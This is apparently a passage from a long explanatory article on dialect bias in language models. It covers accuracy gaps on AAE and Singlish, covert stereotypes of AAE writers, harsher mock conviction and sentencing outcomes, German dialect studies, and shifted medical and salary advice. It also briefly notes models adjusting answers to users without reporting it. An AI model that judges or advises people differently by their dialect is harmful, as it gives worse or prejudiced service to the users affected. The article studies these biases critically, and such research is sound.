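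Linguists call this omission the zero copula, and it is ordinary grammar in both AAE and Singlish. The failure may occur because "jacket machine washable" looks like a list of search terms, so a shopping assistant runs a search. The audit did not test this. The 36 prompts also contain only about nine different wordings, because each question appeared at four levels of formality. Even so, a jump from 6% to 69% is too large to explain by chance.

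The researchers also built a stand-in for Rufus from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it 1,620 prompts. It had no access to Amazon's products, so they could only measure how often its answers were unsure, which was also more often in dialect. The problem is probably not limited to Amazon's model. Harvey and colleagues point out that a test with generated text can show bias against AAE wording but not, by itself, against Black shoppers, who may write quite differently from the rules used to generate the text.

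### Which grammar costs the most

The zero copula also causes problems outside shopping. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same generator to convert yes-or-no questions from Google searches, science exam questions, and MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, into six dialects. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of their three models, lost the most accuracy in Singaporean English on the first two sets, falling from 87.7% to 84.6% on the search questions and from 97.7% to 96.1% on the science questions. On MMLU, its accuracy in Singaporean English fell from 71.5% to 68.7%. Its losses in AAE were 1.9 percentage points on the search questions, 0.7 on the science questions and 2.3 on MMLU.

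The losses over whole sets of questions are much smaller than the reduction of up to 20% given in the paper's abstract. That figure counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so a model's score on them can only stay the same or fall. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard English and Singaporean English. Yet on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, its accuracy in Singaporean English was 78.4%, an apparent loss of 21.6 points. The model had changed many of its answers, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The results for whole sets of questions are therefore a better guide to how much worse the answers get in dialect.

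Pan and colleagues then applied grammatical rules one at a time and examined three in detail: dropping "is" or "are" before a noun ("she a teacher"), using "it" for "there" ("it's a shop on the corner"), and "y'all". On the questions where it applied, each of these rules alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss that the whole dialect caused, and for 64% to 85% in the African American, Appalachian and Southern varieties. Dropping "the" rarely did any harm. Developers might therefore remove much of the loss by training models on a few constructions.

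All of this evidence comes from dialect text produced by rules, but there is also some evidence from real speakers of Indian English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes a study in which Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi tested models on natural conversations between American speakers and between Indian speakers. The models were consistently worse at working out the target word when the speakers were Indian.

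### Reasoning problems in speakers' own words

The most careful accuracy test for AAE is ReDial, the set of problems that Lin and colleagues had AAE speakers rewrite. Unlike the ratings of ChatGPT, its results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. In late 2024, Lin and colleagues gave the original and rewritten problems to 13 models. The table shows the share of problems that each of eight models solved in each version. The last column gives the gap between versions when the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step.

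| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap (points) | Gap with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
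| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 8.6 |

All 13 models did worse in AAE, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B. On average, they solved 59.7% of the standard problems and 52.9% of the AAE ones.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap comes from the 240 planning problems, which ask how long a set of tasks will take when some can run at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of these in standard English and only 31.2% in AAE. With step-by-step reasoning, the AAE figure rose to 66.2%, while the standard English figure hardly changed. GPT-4o could evidently solve many of the AAE planning problems but often failed when it answered without working through them. But step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

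Lin and colleagues also examined the models' errors. In one coding problem, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function" as a general remark and missed the instruction about what to name the function. In logic problems, double negatives such as "He don't take no breaks" caused some of the errors. Having the model restate the problem in standard English before solving it generally improved scores, but scores on AAE problems were still lower than the same models' scores on standard problems without the extra step. Restating also made the replies longer, so AAE speakers who paid by the token would pay more than standard English speakers who didn't need the step.

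### Have the gaps narrowed?

Newer models solve more of these problems in both standard English and AAE, but the gap has narrowed only a little, if at all. In 2026 Yang gave a revised version of ReDial to eight newer or comparable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard problems and 88.0% of the AAE ones, a gap of 3.1 points. The gap was 3.4 points for the smaller version of GPT-5.5 and 4.4 for the larger of two Alibaba Qwen models. All eight models did worse in AAE, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

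Yang had corrected errors in the problems, reworded instructions and made the planning questions stricter, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. But one model, Llama 3.1 70B, was tested on both versions. With step-by-step reasoning, its gap was 4.9 points on the original and 4.4 on the revision, and its overall scores were similar, so a rough comparison seems fair. GPT-5.5's gap is slightly smaller than GPT-4o's 4.3 points and slightly larger than o1-preview's 2.6.

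The error rates are less encouraging, because they have fallen by a smaller proportion on AAE problems than on standard English ones. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 17.4% of the standard problems and 21.6% of the AAE ones, about a quarter more. GPT-5.5 failed 8.9% and 12.0%, about a third more. An AAE speaker using GPT-5.5 still gets fewer wrong answers than a standard English speaker got from GPT-4o in 2024.

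Some of the remaining gap may come from AAE rewrites that lost information, since these would account for a growing share of the errors as models improved. GPT-5.5's gap is about 37 problems out of 1,200, few enough for AAE speakers to check by hand. Unfamiliar text alone is again unlikely to explain the gap. In Yang's tests on smaller models, the AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while scrambled characters and machine translation lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

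*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) compared how well models understood French idioms from Quebec and from France. About 66% of the models did significantly better on the idioms from France. The gap was smaller among the most capable models, but most of those still had one. The two sets contain different expressions, so this is a test of vocabulary, and a model might know fewer Quebec idioms simply because it has read less text from Quebec.

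Some tasks have no single right answer. When a user asks a chatbot to continue or edit something in AAE, a fluent standard version may be the wrong result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives the example of a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Given two ways to continue it, five of six openly available models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six generally preferred standard continuations after AAE text, most strongly after double negatives. An accuracy test would miss this preference, just as it would miss condescension in a correct reply. GPT-5.5's scores on ReDial therefore don't show how native speakers would rate its tone.

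## Does dialect change how a model judges people and what it advises them?

Language models often judge people more harshly when they write in a dialect than when they write the same text in the standard variety, at least when researchers make the models choose. Studies have found this for African American English (AAE) and German dialects, including in decisions about jobs and court verdicts in invented scenarios. It is less certain that dialect changes the advice a chatbot gives its users. Slang and typing errors in patients' messages have changed medical recommendations in one experiment, but it did not test a dialect.

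People also judge each other by dialect. In an interview by Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Chowdhury Abdullah, a researcher at Dalhousie University, describes an American experiment from the late 1990s. Researchers phoned landlords about advertised apartments, speaking in Standard American English, AAE or Chicano English. In that study and later ones, landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about their income. The linguist John Baugh named this "linguistic profiling".

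### What models associate with AAE

The best-known test of whether language models do the same is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, which *Nature* published that year. They adapted the matched-guise test to 12 models, ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each model read an unfinished sentence such as: A person who says "…" tends to be. The gap contained a tweet in either AAE or standard English, and the researchers recorded how probable the model considered various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Where the tweets came in matched pairs, the score for a word *x* was

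score(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log [P(*x* | AAE version of tweet *i*) / P(*x* | standard version of tweet *i*)]

A positive score means the model links the word more with AAE than with standard English, and a negative score means the reverse. If "lazy" is twice as probable after the AAE version of every tweet as after the standard English version, its score is log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in AAE and standard English. The tweets are less controlled, because the two groups of writers may discuss different subjects, but they are closer to the text a model would receive in practice. Both kinds of data gave similar results, so the main figures combine them.

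The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys, starting in 1933, of Americans' racial stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models explicitly about African Americans. The table shows the five strongest associations in some of these cases.

| Who was judging whom | Strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, on African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
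| Americans in 2012, on African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, on African Americans | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, on writers of AAE | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, on African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, on writers of AAE | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

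GPT-4 described the group only favourably when a prompt named it, but described people who write in the group's dialect only unfavourably. GPT-2, an older model trained without human feedback, described both unfavourably. Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with the named group overt and those with the dialect covert, because the dialect prompts never mention race.

They conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the surveys asked people about African Americans by name, which measures overt stereotypes, and respondents may have held back views they knew to be unacceptable. A like-for-like comparison would have people judge the same tweets. In an earlier experiment, people who listened to a speaker giving an alibi found the speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when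 the alibi was in AAE than when it was in standard English.

There is better evidence that the models judge African Americans as a named group more favourably than writers of AAE. To see how this gap arises, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They rated how favourable each model's associations were on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans as a named group. For writers of AAE it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. Larger models were also more favourable than smaller ones towards the named group but less favourable towards writers of AAE, although they were better at processing AAE.

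Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. But the data equally support saying only that training changed the models' answers to questions that name a group and left their answers to prompts in dialect much the same. Developers know to look for insults about named groups. They are less likely to check what a model predicts after "they be feelin too real", so training is less likely to correct those predictions.

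### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then used the same method with the names of 84 occupations instead of adjectives. The models linked AAE least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard. Singer, musician and comedian also ranked high. Occupations with stronger links to AAE tended to have lower prestige, but this relationship accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

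The average score across all occupations was −0.046, so the models were slightly less likely to connect an AAE writer with any job. With natural logarithms, that makes the typical occupation about 4% or 5% less probable after an AAE tweet. The difference was small but had the same direction in every model.

In the court experiments, the only evidence was a text by the defendant, written in AAE or in standard English. In one experiment, the prompt said the person was accused of an unspecified crime, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "convicted" and "acquitted". In the other, the prompt said the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

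| Outcome | AAE | Standard English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

The difference in convictions appeared in every model that could be tested. The difference in death sentences appeared in every family of models except T5, where the larger versions followed the pattern but the "base" version went against it. Only the comparison between the two columns is informative. The rates themselves mean little, because a tweet about bad dreams is no evidence of a crime, and a model that convicts 62% of defendants on that basis is not weighing evidence in any useful sense.

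The difference may not be due to dialect alone. In Hofmann and colleagues' example, the standard English version changes "be" to "am", but it also changes "cus" to "because" and "feelin" to "feel", which are changes of register, not dialect. The researchers dealt with this partly by testing eight features of AAE separately. Each one produced negative stereotypes, including the habitual "be" and the missing "is", which are grammatical features that have little to do with formality. Texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes. Further tests suggested that the models were not simply judging any dialect or any departure from standard English negatively. Informality may have added to the effect, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

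### German dialects

Most of those models are now very old, and AAE is closely tied to race in the United States. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested newer models on dialects that people mainly associate with regions and the countryside. Hofmann is also a co-author, so this isn't an entirely independent check, but it uses a different method.

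The researchers took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then presented ten models with two writers, one who wrote in dialect and one who wrote in standard German. In half of the tests the model saw the passages themselves (the dialect cue), and in the other half it saw only a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect" (the explicit cue).

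In the first task, the model received ten adjectives in random order, five for a trait such as "uneducated" and five for its opposite, and assigned each adjective to one of the writers. The score was

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern.

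In the second task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. For example, it had to decide which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers, or who should live among skyscrapers and who near open fields.

All ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, showed significant bias against dialect writers in the adjective task, and all ten also showed it in their recommendations. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's summary of the results, *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), reports that models tended to link dialect writers with farm work, anger-management workshops and rural homes. The bias was stronger in larger models of the same family, as with AAE. It also persisted when the researchers compared dialect with deliberately "noisy" standard German, so unusual spelling alone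 doesn't explain it.

Some of these associations are worse than others. Dialect speakers in Germany have historically been more concentrated in the countryside, so a model that labels a dialect writer "rural" may be using a real but crude statistical pattern. That justification is much weaker for "careless" or "uneducated" when both writers have produced the same encyclopaedia article and the texts differ only in language variety.

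The label produced more bias than the dialect itself. With AAE, naming the group led to favourable answers, but Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, whereas Bui and colleagues named a way of writing. Both results make sense if developers train models to be careful about race but not about dialect. The label is also a much clearer signal than a passage of Saterfrisian, which a model may not recognise, and it leaves the model with nothing else on which to base a choice.

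Whether the models associated dialect with friendliness depended on the task. German surveys have found that people regard some dialects as friendlier than the standard language. In the adjective task, the models tended to give the friendly words to the standard writer instead. In the recommendations, they followed the usual stereotype, which would match the dialect writer with the "chatty" new colleague rather than the "distant" one. Neither score should therefore be read as a fixed attitude inside the model.

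### Race or prestige?

AAE suggests that the writer is Black, and it has less prestige than Standard American English. If a model rates it lower, either could be the reason. Abdullah and his supervisor at Dalhousie, Rita Orji, designed a study to separate the two effects. It won a best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026.

Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties: Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and inspect, judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Each relationship is more personal than the last, and bias might grow with it. The researchers measured how strongly each model connected the writer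 with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable".

The two Nigerian varieties are useful because both suggest a Black writer but differ in status. Nigerian Standard English is the variety of the government, the national news media and educated speakers, while Pidgin has much less formal prestige. If models responded only to prestige, they should judge Nigerian Standard English about as well as the American standard, and Pidgin more like AAE. If they responded only to race, they should judge AAE and both Nigerian varieties worse than Standard American English by similar amounts.

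In practice, other factors complicate the comparison. Nigerian varieties also suggest that the writer is foreign, which may influence a landlord or a model trained on landlords' texts. Pidgin is further from standard English than AAE is, so a model may understand it less well. And a short sentence in Nigerian Standard English can look almost the same as an American one, so a model might treat them alike because it didn't detect a difference, rather than because it had no racial prejudice.

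Abdullah and Orji found that models associate different varieties with different stereotypes, which agrees with the earlier work on AAE and German by other researchers. The finding alone doesn't establish whether race or prestige matters more. Dalhousie News reports more than half a million scored observations, but 260 sentence groups in four varieties, tested with ten models and three relationships, give 31,200 combinations, so each combination must have been scored many times, for instance with different adjectives. Repeated scoring makes the results more precise for these sentences but adds no new examples of how people write.

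A smaller study suggests that a model can rate even a prestigious local standard lower. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba had GPT-4 rate the professionalism of news texts from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave lower scores to the versions in Nigerian English and listed local features as "errors" or "informalities". The study used only one model and four pairs of texts, so its result is closer to an illustration than a measurement. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports a parallel pattern for spoken accents. Models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers, who all read the same script.

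### From judging the writer to advising the writer

Someone who asks a chatbot for help is asking for advice, not an assessment of their character, so their dialect or slang matters here only if it changes that advice.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the clinical facts. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrasing, and "colourful" language with slang or dramatic expressions. Four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller model built for medical use, then judged whether each patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test.

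After the alterations, the models recommended managing at home about 7% to 9% more often. Colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made more errors for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women to stay at home. In a separate test with conversations between a patient and a model, altering the wording again reduced accuracy.

Tone sometimes conveys medical information. A patient who writes "I think it might be a bit sore" may well be in less pain than one who writes "my leg is killing me", and a doctor could reasonably take that into account. But this can't justify a model responding to typing errors or extra spaces. In follow-up work, the same kinds of change did not reduce human clinicians' accuracy, which suggests that the models should have ignored them.

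The study did not test AAE, Singlish or any other dialect. A language model wrote the altered messages, so the slang may not be what patients would write. The study still shows that informal wording can change what a model recommends to someone who needs care, even when the symptoms are the same. Patients who write in dialect will often write informally too, and they would then face this effect whether or not the dialect adds to it.

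In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs of identity in a user's writing affected answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. They recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones, but higher salaries for women than for men. On factual questions about politics, answers leaned more conservative for older users and more liberal for younger ones.

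These differences matter more to a user than a shift in adjectives, because people act on salary figures. But groups differ in more than dialect when they write. Older and younger users, for example, may differ in word choice, punctuation and subject as well as slang. The study therefore supports the claim that a user's language can change an answer, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from dialect. Gendered wording may have a similar effect. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) reports research in which chatbots produced less polished workplace writing when the prompt used language more common among women.

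### What a probe can show about an ordinary chat

Most of the evidence on dialect itself comes from probes in which a model completes a sentence or picks from fixed options. Harvey and colleagues, who tested Amazon's shopping assistant, argue that such tests do not carry over directly to chatbots. Several reasons support their view.

A probe's score is the natural log of a ratio of probabilities, so a word can score high and still be very rare. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.1% after a standard tweet and 0.2% after one in African American English. Its score is 0.69, but in a thousand completions it would appear about twice instead of once. A word that went from 30% to 40% would score only 0.29, yet it would appear about a hundred more times, so a reader would notice that change and almost certainly miss the change in "lazy".

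Counting only which of two options is more probable creates a different distortion. If a model gives conviction a probability of 49.5% after the standard text and 50.5% after the AAE text, the first counts as an acquittal and the second as a conviction. A difference of 6.6 points in the conviction rate could therefore reflect large changes in a few cases or tiny changes in many that were nearly tied. This distinction doesn't matter when a program automatically takes the more probable option, because the defendant or applicant gets the worse result either way, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that writes a paragraph.

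Fixed options also remove the best answer. If a model is asked whether to convict someone based on a tweet, a sensible reply is that a tweet is not enough evidence. The probes by Hofmann and colleagues gave no credit for that reply, and Bui and colleagues had the models assign each adjective to one writer or the other. A chatbot that would normally decline to guess can look prejudiced when the test forces it to. The results still show which way it leans when it has to choose, which is what matters if an employer uses it to sort applicants into two piles.

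A chatbot produces its text from word probabilities, so a large enough bias in them should eventually appear in what it writes. It did appear in the German recommendations and in GPT-4's remarks on Nigerian news texts. Abdullah therefore goes too far in telling Smith that the bias sits in the probabilities "rather than in the text it finally produces", so that ordinary testing of outputs will miss it. If that were always true, chatbot users would have little to fear from the bias, and the danger would be limited to systems that read the probabilities directly. The claim is more defensible for a small bias, which is hard to detect in text and much easier to detect in probabilities.

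In the probes and the German tasks, the model has to describe or place a dialect writer who is a third party. In a normal chat, the dialect writer is the user, and most of the reply is about the user's problem. A model that links AAE with "lazy" in a probe might still give the person whose little brother is late exactly the same advice about alarm clocks. It might also recommend a social worker more often, which a list of adjectives would not show.

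To test whether dialect changes a chatbot's advice, researchers would need to collect open-ended replies to many matched requests and have raters who see only the replies record what each one recommends. If a chatbot suggested outside help in 5% of replies to requests in standard English and 8% of replies to the African American English versions, researchers would need roughly 1,050 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

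## Does the model respond to who the user seems to be, or to the wording?

On present evidence, models respond more to the wording of a prompt than to any guess about who wrote it. Guesses about the user probably have some effect too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

A prompt in dialect could get a different answer for three main reasons. The model may infer from the wording that the user belongs to a group, such as Black Americans, and adjust its answer to that group (inferred identity). It may react to the words and grammar themselves, as Amazon's shopping assistant apparently did when a question lacked "is" (linguistic form). Or it may shift its style toward that of the prompt (mirroring).

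These explanations make different predictions about the request for help with the late brother:

| Test | Inferred identity | Linguistic form | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes standard English but states that they are Black | Same change as for AAE | No such change | No change |
| The user writes AAE but states that they are white | Change shrinks or disappears | Change remains | Change remains |
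| The answer can only be "yes", "no" or a number | Change possible | Change possible | Little or no change |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The uninflected "be" might hint at the writer's race and also make the sentence harder for the model to process.

### Four ways to signal race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several cues to the same race. They expanded 501 requests for advice, taken from Kearney and colleagues' collection, into 14,440. The requests were about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether some treatment was illegal. The user's race should not affect any of the answers.

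The researchers then signalled race in four ways. In three, they began the prompt with a note giving a first name (such as Tyrone), a note stating the user's race, or an earlier conversation by a Black or white user. In the fourth, they had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, translate the request into AAE, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

This produced 14.8 million prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Only 14,440 of them, about 0.1%, are in AAE, because each request has one AAE version but 200 versions for every list of names. The large total therefore adds little to the evidence on dialect.

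For each request, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one. They then correlated the changes from one cue with the changes from another. If a model inferred the same race from every cue and adjusted its answers to that race, the correlations should be close to 1.

| Cues for the same group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
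| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| AAE and other cues | 0.49 |

The changes from AAE have a correlation of 0.49 with the changes from another cue, so they share only about a quarter of their variation. This is evidence against the model having a single response to users it takes to be Black, but the low correlation is partly due to the prompt format. Names and stated race both appeared in a note before the request, while the AAE prompts had no note. Notes with Black and white names changed the answers almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99, so most of that change must come from having a note at all. The AAE prompts would therefore match the other cues less well even if the model did respond to race.

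### What the models guess when asked

Tonneau and colleagues also told the models to classify the writer of each prompt as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue signalled a Black user. Ranges span the results from different name lists and conversation collections.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
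| AAE | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black for fewer than one in ten AAE prompts, so an explicit guess of "Black" can't explain most of its responses to AAE. OLMo never made that guess from AAE, yet it showed the largest dialect differences of the three models. When the request was in AAE, it recommended salaries about 8% lower and answered "yes" about 4% and 8% more often on the other two tasks. This pattern fits a response to wording much better than a response to who the user seems to be.

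However, OLMo's failure to identify AAE writers may show only that it is bad at this task, since it also failed to identify about a third of the users whose prompts stated that they were Black. A model's stated guess can also differ from its internal processing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes shape what models assume about users, cites earlier work in which models adjusted their answers to the user but did not report doing so. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise concludes that tests of a model's behaviour underestimate the demographic associations inside it.

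Even when a model correctly guesses who the user is, that doesn't prove it uses the guess in its answer. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off internal features of Gemma 2 9B that contributed to racial and gender stereotypes about professions. The model stereotyped less but could still recognise the demographic associations of names. This suggests that recognising a group and stereotyping it are at least partly separate processes in that model, although the experiment did not include dialect.

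### What readability explains

To test linguistic form more directly, Tonneau and colleagues measured the readability of each prompt with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The prompts without a cue averaged about grade 6. AAE lowered the level by 0.65 grades, while the earlier conversations raised it by about five grades.

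The researchers then compared different versions of the same request, using readability, the race the cue signalled and the race the model guessed to predict the answers. Readability was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and task, and the model's guess was significant in seven. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended $1,239 more when it classified the user as Black than as white, and $254 less for each extra grade of reading difficulty.

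With this many prompts, even tiny effects are statistically significant. For Llama, the three factors together explained less than 5% of the variation in medical and legal answers, and about 0.1% in salaries. Most of the differences in readability also came from the earlier conversations, so the nine-for-nine result mainly reflects those conversations.

Readability does not explain OLMo's response to AAE. OLMo recommended about $400 more for each extra grade level of readability, so a drop of 0.65 of a grade should lower a salary by about $260. The observed drop of 8% would be $6,400 on a salary of $80,000. On the medical and legal questions, readability predicts slightly fewer "yes" answers in AAE, but OLMo gave more. If OLMo was reacting to linguistic form, it must have been reacting to something other than readability, such as grammar. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*,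 grammar was the strongest trigger of the models' preference for standard English. But grammar is also a good clue to the writer's identity, so those models could have been responding to either the wording or who the writer seemed to be.

In a separate analysis of the AAE prompts alone, readability was significant in eight of the nine pairs. The guess of "Black" could be tested in six and was significant in three. When Llama guessed that an AAE writer was Black, it recommended salaries about $11,000 lower than when it guessed white, while GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $6,200 higher. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that both linguistic form and inferred identity contribute. They may be right, but this analysis did not compare versions of the same request. If Llama guessed "Black" more often for lower-paid jobs, the same pattern would appear even if the guess had no effect on the salaries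 it recommended.

### How one cue can reverse the result of an audit

Researchers who audit a model for racial bias often use a single cue, such as names. Tonneau and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the cue. For each cue, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine model-task pairs, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, so one auditor could report that Black users got about 4% fewer answers in their favour, and another that they got about 2% more.

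Each auditor would have measured their own cue correctly, but every cue brings other changes with it. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and introduces a topic. Suppose the model lowers an outcome by 1% for Black users, but the other features of a cue raise it by 3%. An audit with that cue would find a 2% advantage for Black users, although the model disadvantages them. Because the differences between groups are small, these side effects can easily determine which group appears to be favored.

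Tonneau and colleagues calculated that an audit using one cue would find a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine pairs. But the majority is not necessarily right, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, which nearly always show the same direction as each other. Names therefore counted three times towards the majority and dialect only once.

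The AAE prompts also contain more than dialect. One native speaker checked all 546 translated phrases and corrected two, so the check relies on one person's judgment. The translation turned "bruising" into "bruizin'", where the "z" changes the spelling but not the pronunciation, and sometimes replaced "Chicago" with "Chi-Town". A model might respond to the odd spelling or the nickname rather than to AAE grammar.

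The comparison group causes another problem. Tonneau and colleagues compared AAE with ordinary standard English. Llama and OLMo nearly always classified users of standard English as white, but GPT-5.2 usually classified their race as unknown. For GPT-5.2, the dialect ratio therefore compares a possible sign of a Black user with no sign of race, while the ratio for names compares Black names with white ones. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between cues.

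*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on cues without using dialect. It tested six cues to a user's age, gender or race on seven models. When the user's message stated the characteristic, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. When the cue was a name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), they differed significantly in only one. On two tasks, the difference between Black and white users also reversed depending on whether the cue was stated race or earlier conversations.

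Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a statement such as "I am Black" as a request to take race into account. Few people state their race when asking about their symptoms, so an audit that uses only stated identity may exaggerate what most users experience. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that stating a Black identity also made refusals more common.

### The subject of the conversation

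In ordinary conversations, what people talk about may affect a chatbot's answers more than who they are or how they write. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salary, health, law, benefits and politics to about 34,500 real conversations with users who had reported characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Some differences between groups were statistically significant, but the largest gap in recommended salary between groups was $571. Individual conversations changed the recommendation by up to $20,000.

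The subject of the conversation was generally the best predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel, and lower ones after a conversation about budget travel or looking for work. Younger users talked more about job searches, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. Llama could produce this difference without inferring their age. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, was asked to guess seven characteristics of the users. Its guesses were more accurate than always naming the largest group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

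The salaries Gemma gave users varied more with the broad subject they discussed than with their group, but much of the difference between users remained unexplained. Two users from the same group who discussed the same subject still got salaries that differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference was $1,508 when only the group differed and $1,678 when only the subject did.

This study used some of the same conversations as Kearney and colleagues, who found lower salaries for non-white users. That difference may partly reflect topics that some groups discuss more often. But differences in topic cannot explain the matched-guise results for AAE, because both versions of each text have the same content.

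### Testing for mirroring

Tonneau and colleagues' experiment could not test whether the model copies the prompt's style, because an answer such as "yes" or a salary has no style. To test this, researchers have to let the model write freely.

Van Koevering and Field (2026) did this in *It's How You Ask*, the study of workplace writing that Dobson reported. The two Johns Hopkins researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used wording that earlier research had found more common among women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of "I". The other used direct wording more common among men. GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral then answered both versions.

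The women-associated wording generally led to simpler, less formal replies, most clearly in emails and job applications. The table shows GPT-4's averages. The grade levels come from a follow-up experiment that also varied the name at the end of the document.

| Measure of the reply | Women-associated wording | Men-associated wording |
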